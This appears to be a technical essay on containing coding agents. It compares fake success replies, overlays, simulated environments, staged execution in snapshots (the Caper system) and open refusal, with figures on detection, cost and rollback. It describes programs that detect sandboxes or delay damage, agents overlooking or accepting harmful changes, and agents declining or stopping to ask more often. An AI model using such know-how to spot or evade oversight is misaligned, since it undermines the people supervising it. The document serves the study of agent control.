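Honeypot sessions are often short. *HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) tested a honeypot with a set of recorded attacks in which the average session had about 20 commands. Coding agents can work for much longer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one session may run through hundreds of cycles of tool calls and results. A decoy's success in holding an attacker for 20 commands is therefore weak evidence that a fake would last through a large software project.

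The formula counts only the commands that check the fake by reading something that depends on it. If one command in ten does this, 500 commands contain 50 checks. With p at 1%, the fake then has a 61% chance of lasting, compared with 0.7% if every command were a check. A fake write to a file that nobody opens again may face no checks.

Errors also tend to cluster in certain fakes. Suppose 90% of fakes contain no detectable error, and the other 10% have a 10% chance of exposure at every check. The average chance of exposure on the first check is still 1%, but about 90% of the fakes last 500 checks, and almost all the flawed ones fail early. A missing log entry is this kind of error, because it contradicts the fake every time the agent opens the log, and only then.

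The growing list of dependent facts has the opposite effect. If p starts at 0.01% and rises by another 0.01% with each check, the chance of lasting 100 checks is 60%, and the chance of lasting 500 is about three in a million. If p stayed at 0.01%, the chance of lasting 500 would be 95%.

The agent also may not notice contradictions that expose a fake. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the harmful cases where the report showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong. People chose to publish these complaints, so the share may not hold for ordinary sessions. Still, the reports suggest that a fake can last longer than its contradictions would imply, though the operator then has more false work to deal with at the end.

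### What the upkeep costs

Storage is usually the least demanding part, because Dong and colleagues' system can save only the changed blocks of a file. Keeping a full 250-megabyte copy of a project after each of 500 commands would take 125 gigabytes, so developers limit how much history they keep. For example, the agent program Hermes keeps at most 20 saved states per project by default and omits files over 10 megabytes, according to *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Hermes saves these states for recovery, not deception, but an operator who relied on them might find that the state from before the fake was gone.

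Model calls can cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how the operator uses them. HydraPoT reduces the cost by choosing among three ways to answer each command:

- Cowrie, the scripted honeypot, answers requests for information that don't depend on earlier commands.
- A nine-billion-parameter model on the operator's own computer handles other reads, new files and ordinary changes.
- A cloud model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, handles commands with larger effects, such as starting services, running programs and changing passwords.

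Saengtong and colleagues replayed 2,179 commands from 109 recorded attacks. This policy sent only 531 of them to the cloud model, which cut the number of tokens processed in the cloud from 11.8 million to 3.2 million (72.6%). The total cost fell from $1.98 to $0.54. These totals include cloud fees and electricity, but not hardware or labor.

The savings reduced accuracy somewhat. HydraPoT's replies exactly matched a real machine's for 28.6% of commands, versus 31.1% when the cloud model answered everything and 25.4% for Cowrie alone. Many mismatches may be harmless, but none of the three setups comes close to the low error rate that a 500-check task would need.

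To keep the three consistent, HydraPoT gives the models a shared record of files, software, users, security settings, services and the current folder. Saengtong and colleagues tested it with 29 pairs of commands in which one responder made a change and another had to report it. With the shared record, every second reply was correct. Without it, the share of correct replies ranged from 15% to 79%. Each test ended after two commands, so the results show that a change can pass from one responder to another but don't show whether the record stays accurate for hours.

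Such a record also saves tokens. If a simulator instead receives the full history with every request, and each command adds 200 tokens, then 100 commands require about 1 million input tokens in total, and 500 require about 25 million. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the total still grows with the square of the number of commands.

Generating 500 replies would cost about 12 cents at HydraPoT's average rate. Long and colleagues measured 19 cents and 38 seconds per terminal reply for Trace2Env, so 500 of those replies would cost $95 and add more than five hours of waiting. Critique refinement would take 15,500 model calls for 500 replies.

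The engineering work grows with the number of tools. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes private until the user accepts them. It took 2,700 lines of code inside the operating system and 8,000 outside it, and it manages only files. An operator who also wanted to fake email, payments and a task tracker would need separate rules for what each service should show after a faked action.

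Labor may be the largest expense, and cheaper models barely reduce it. Someone has to watch the agent, decide when to end the deception, and correct any false information it gave others. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, ten minutes of this work costs $10, about as much as 40,000 HydraPoT replies.

### Running the command in a copy

Staged execution avoids much of this upkeep, because real programs work out the consequences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called Caper that does this for every command a coding agent types into a terminal:

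1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, attempted connections and printed output. The agent has to wait for the result.
3. A separate language model reads a summary of these effects, together with the user's request, and decides whether the request covers them.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the real output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

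The trial run matters because the same command can do different things in different projects, and a guard that reads only the command can't tell what it will do. For example, `make clean && make` deletes temporary build files and rebuilds the program in one project, but deletes the source code in another that has a different build script.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

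| What the deciding model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and another prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last two rows differ in harm by four tasks, which could be chance, but the difference in mistaken blocks is not due to chance. A model that had to predict the effects remained unsure about harmless tools, whereas a trial run showed that they were harmless. An operator who answered blocks with fake success would mislead far fewer honest agents by deciding what to block after a trial run, but by then the operator would already have the real result to give them.

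Of 682 broader tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% without an approval step and 14.8% with the best of six existing systems. But the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without an approval step, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

The trial run adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The median decision takes another 3.2 seconds, and the model calls cost about two cents per task. Over 500 allowed commands, the typical delays would add up to roughly half an hour.

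Neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to Caper. A hostile program could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or delay its damage until a later command. Caper keeps the state from the trial run, so an allowed command runs only once, but approving that run doesn't show what the program will do next time.

### How fast and reliable the copies are

The simplest method is to copy the project folder before each risky command. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested this on a 250-megabyte folder, and the system restored it after all 20 deliberately caused failures. A software installation took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan reports this as a 14.5% overhead, but the increase is 39%. The test was small, and the system restored files only when a command returned an error, so changes made by a harmful command that reported success would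 have stayed in place.

Saving a whole virtual machine captures running programs, which copying files doesn't, but each save took between 0.57 and 1.31 seconds in tests by Dong and colleagues. At one second each, 500 saves would add more than eight minutes. Their own system, DeltaBox, copies only what has changed and does so while the agent's model is writing its next command, so the agent doesn't wait. Returning to an earlier state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. They built DeltaBox for agents that try many approaches and often go back, which requires more speed than handling a single blocked action.

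*Returning to Development States* (2026) concludes that when the work consists mainly of files, keeping simpler records or just starting again is often enough. Full snapshots become more useful when the agent's progress is in databases, running services or installed software. The timeout task is a mixed case, since the edit is one line in a file but the evidence that it worked comes from a service.

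Ordinary overlays can also reach a limit on the number of layers. Zhong and colleagues took repeated snapshots with OverlayFS, the overlay built into Linux, by adding a layer for each one. It failed at about 50 because the list of layers was too long for the operating system to accept. An operator who added a layer after every command would reach that limit early in a long session. YoloFS keeps its history in a separate log and handled hundreds of snapshots. It took 3.5 seconds longer than an ordinary file system to save a programming project with more than 100,000 changed files. BranchFS, a research alternative, added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then stopped because of a bug.

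Someone still has to inspect the staged changes. YoloFS shows the agent a list of altered files after each command and lets it undo the changes. In Zhong and colleagues' 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they seemed to fit the task, although the user could still reject them. In the larger test by Wu, Chen and colleagues, agents using YoloFS undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of all the tasks ended in harm. Agents can evidently overlook a contradiction even when the system displays it. That would help a fake response go unnoticed, but it is also a reason not to let an agent inspect the results of its own commands.

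### Effects that leave the copy

A snapshot can restore the settings file, but it can't retrieve an inspection report that has already reached the client. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for coordinating several agents. The system requires developers to write an undo step when they build each tool. For example, a tool saves a database's contents before deleting it. *CoAgent* lists external email and payments as actions that no undo step can reverse, so the system delays them until they can no longer conflict with unfinished work.

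*Cordon* (2026) takes a similar approach and holds all outside effects until the system has checked the work and committed it. In *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), an agent can safely act before a decision is made if the action changes nothing outside the system, if repeating it with corrected input replaces the first result without creating a duplicate, or if the system can hold back the outside effect. An upload that takes effect immediately under a new record number meets none of these conditions.

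The agent needs a reply while the upload waits. "The upload is queued for approval" is true, and the agent can continue with work that doesn't need the record number. "Upload complete" would be another fake success, even though the rest of the system uses staged execution. Caper avoids the issue by switching the network off, so uploads fail with an error. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could instead send the traffic to a program that records requests and returns placeholders. Those placeholders would have the same weaknesses as any other mock network responses.

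Waiting also has limits, because the client's deadline may pass and the agent can't respond to a confirmation that hasn't arrived. Some services let the sender cancel afterward, which is known in the literature as compensation. Yan gives the example of renting a cloud server and then shutting it down. Shutting it down stops further charges but doesn't remove the bill for the first hour or undo anything other people did with the server.

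Remote services could make staging much easier. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that they treat writes as tentative until the sender confirms them, label all the effects of a task so that the service can reverse them together, and offer lightweight private copies. The client could then store the inspection report as a real draft, and the agent could open it, list it and check its page count. But outside companies would have to rebuild their systems to support this. Even basic rollback is uncommon in agent research; *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a mechanism for it in only 27 of 435 works.

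### Ending a faked branch

Suppose the operator fakes the timeout edit at command 40 in a private copy, and the agent finishes at command 500. The copy is now a branch, a separate version of the system that began as a duplicate of the real one. The operator has four main ways to end it:

- **Merge everything.** This saves all the agent's work, but it also makes the blocked edit real.
- **Return to command 39.** This removes the edit along with 460 later commands, many of which had nothing to do with it.
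- **Keep the unaffected work.** Somebody has to trace what depended on the timeout, remove it and run the tests again.
- **Tell the agent.** The agent can repair its own work, but it also learns that its tools sometimes return false results.

To trace dependencies, the operator needs a record of what each command read, and has to start collecting it before sending the fake response. Even then, the record may miss ways the fake response influenced the agent's decisions. For example, the agent might have chosen one design over another because it believed slow connections would last 60 seconds, but the resulting code may never mention the timeout.

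Merging is also harder if colleagues have changed the real system in the meantime. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes branches that merge in a single operation, which takes work proportional to the number of changes. When several branches compete, the first to merge wins. That rule suits an agent that tries five solutions and keeps one, but it doesn't combine a day of the agent's work with a day of a colleague's. YoloFS leaves conflicts between sessions to other systems. *Tracking State Footprints* calls for a merge step that makes conflicts visible, though somebody would still have to resolve them.

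Discarding the branch can leave the agent with false beliefs. The coding agent Cline lets a user restore the project files, the conversation or both. If the operator restores only the files, the conversation still contains the claims that the timeout is 60 and that the tests passed. If the operator restores both, the agent also forgets anything useful it learned during those 460 commands.

*Safe to Resume?* shows that such mismatches happen even when every part of a restore works correctly. In its central example, an agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. A restore then brings back the old files but keeps the record of the scan, so the agent may release the malicious version as safe. A restore also doesn't undo effects outside the system. If it returns an agent to a point before it made a payment, the money is still gone, and the agent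 may pay again. Wu, Li and colleagues examined three types of system, which save the agent's workflow, its project files or a whole machine, and found failures of these kinds in all three.

Honest staging has the same difficulties with merging, but the agent knows from the start that its work is provisional. It can keep risky changes in separate commits and note which later steps rely on them. An agent that believes the edit is final has no reason to do either.

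These burdens grow with every command, so an operator who fakes a success has reason to decide in advance when to stop. With p at 1%, a fake has a 90% chance of lasting ten checks. Stopping after ten commands also leaves at most ten to sort out. That may be enough to show whether an agent that tried to delete a log goes on to copy the data, but not how it would behave over a whole project.

### The methods compared

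In this table, the full copy includes staged execution when the operator copies the whole machine.

| Method | When it stays consistent | What grows with the task | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Only if nothing later depends on the claimed change | Work based on a false fact | Somebody corrects the agent's report and redoes the affected work |
| Overlay | While every program that reads the files uses the private view | Changed files, snapshots and conflicts with other people's edits | Merge or discard the private files |
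| Simulator model | While its replies agree with its record and with any real system the agent can reach | Model calls, delay and errors in the record | Redo the simulated work for real |
| Full copy | While everything the task needs is on the copied machines | Snapshots, updates from the real system and outside actions that have to wait | Merge or discard the copy, and deal separately with outside effects |
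| Open refusal | Always, because the reply is true | Repeated attempts and searches for another route | Nothing to merge or discard |

Open refusal can waste time too. Yan's agent, which used a model with only 26 million parameters, sometimes repeated a forbidden command unchanged. A more capable agent did better in one of Caper's tests. The user had asked it to update a database, but the update command also deleted three tables. Caper restored the database and told the agent that the database had shrunk and that there was no backup. The agent made a backup, found the script that performed only the update, and finished the task with the tables intact.
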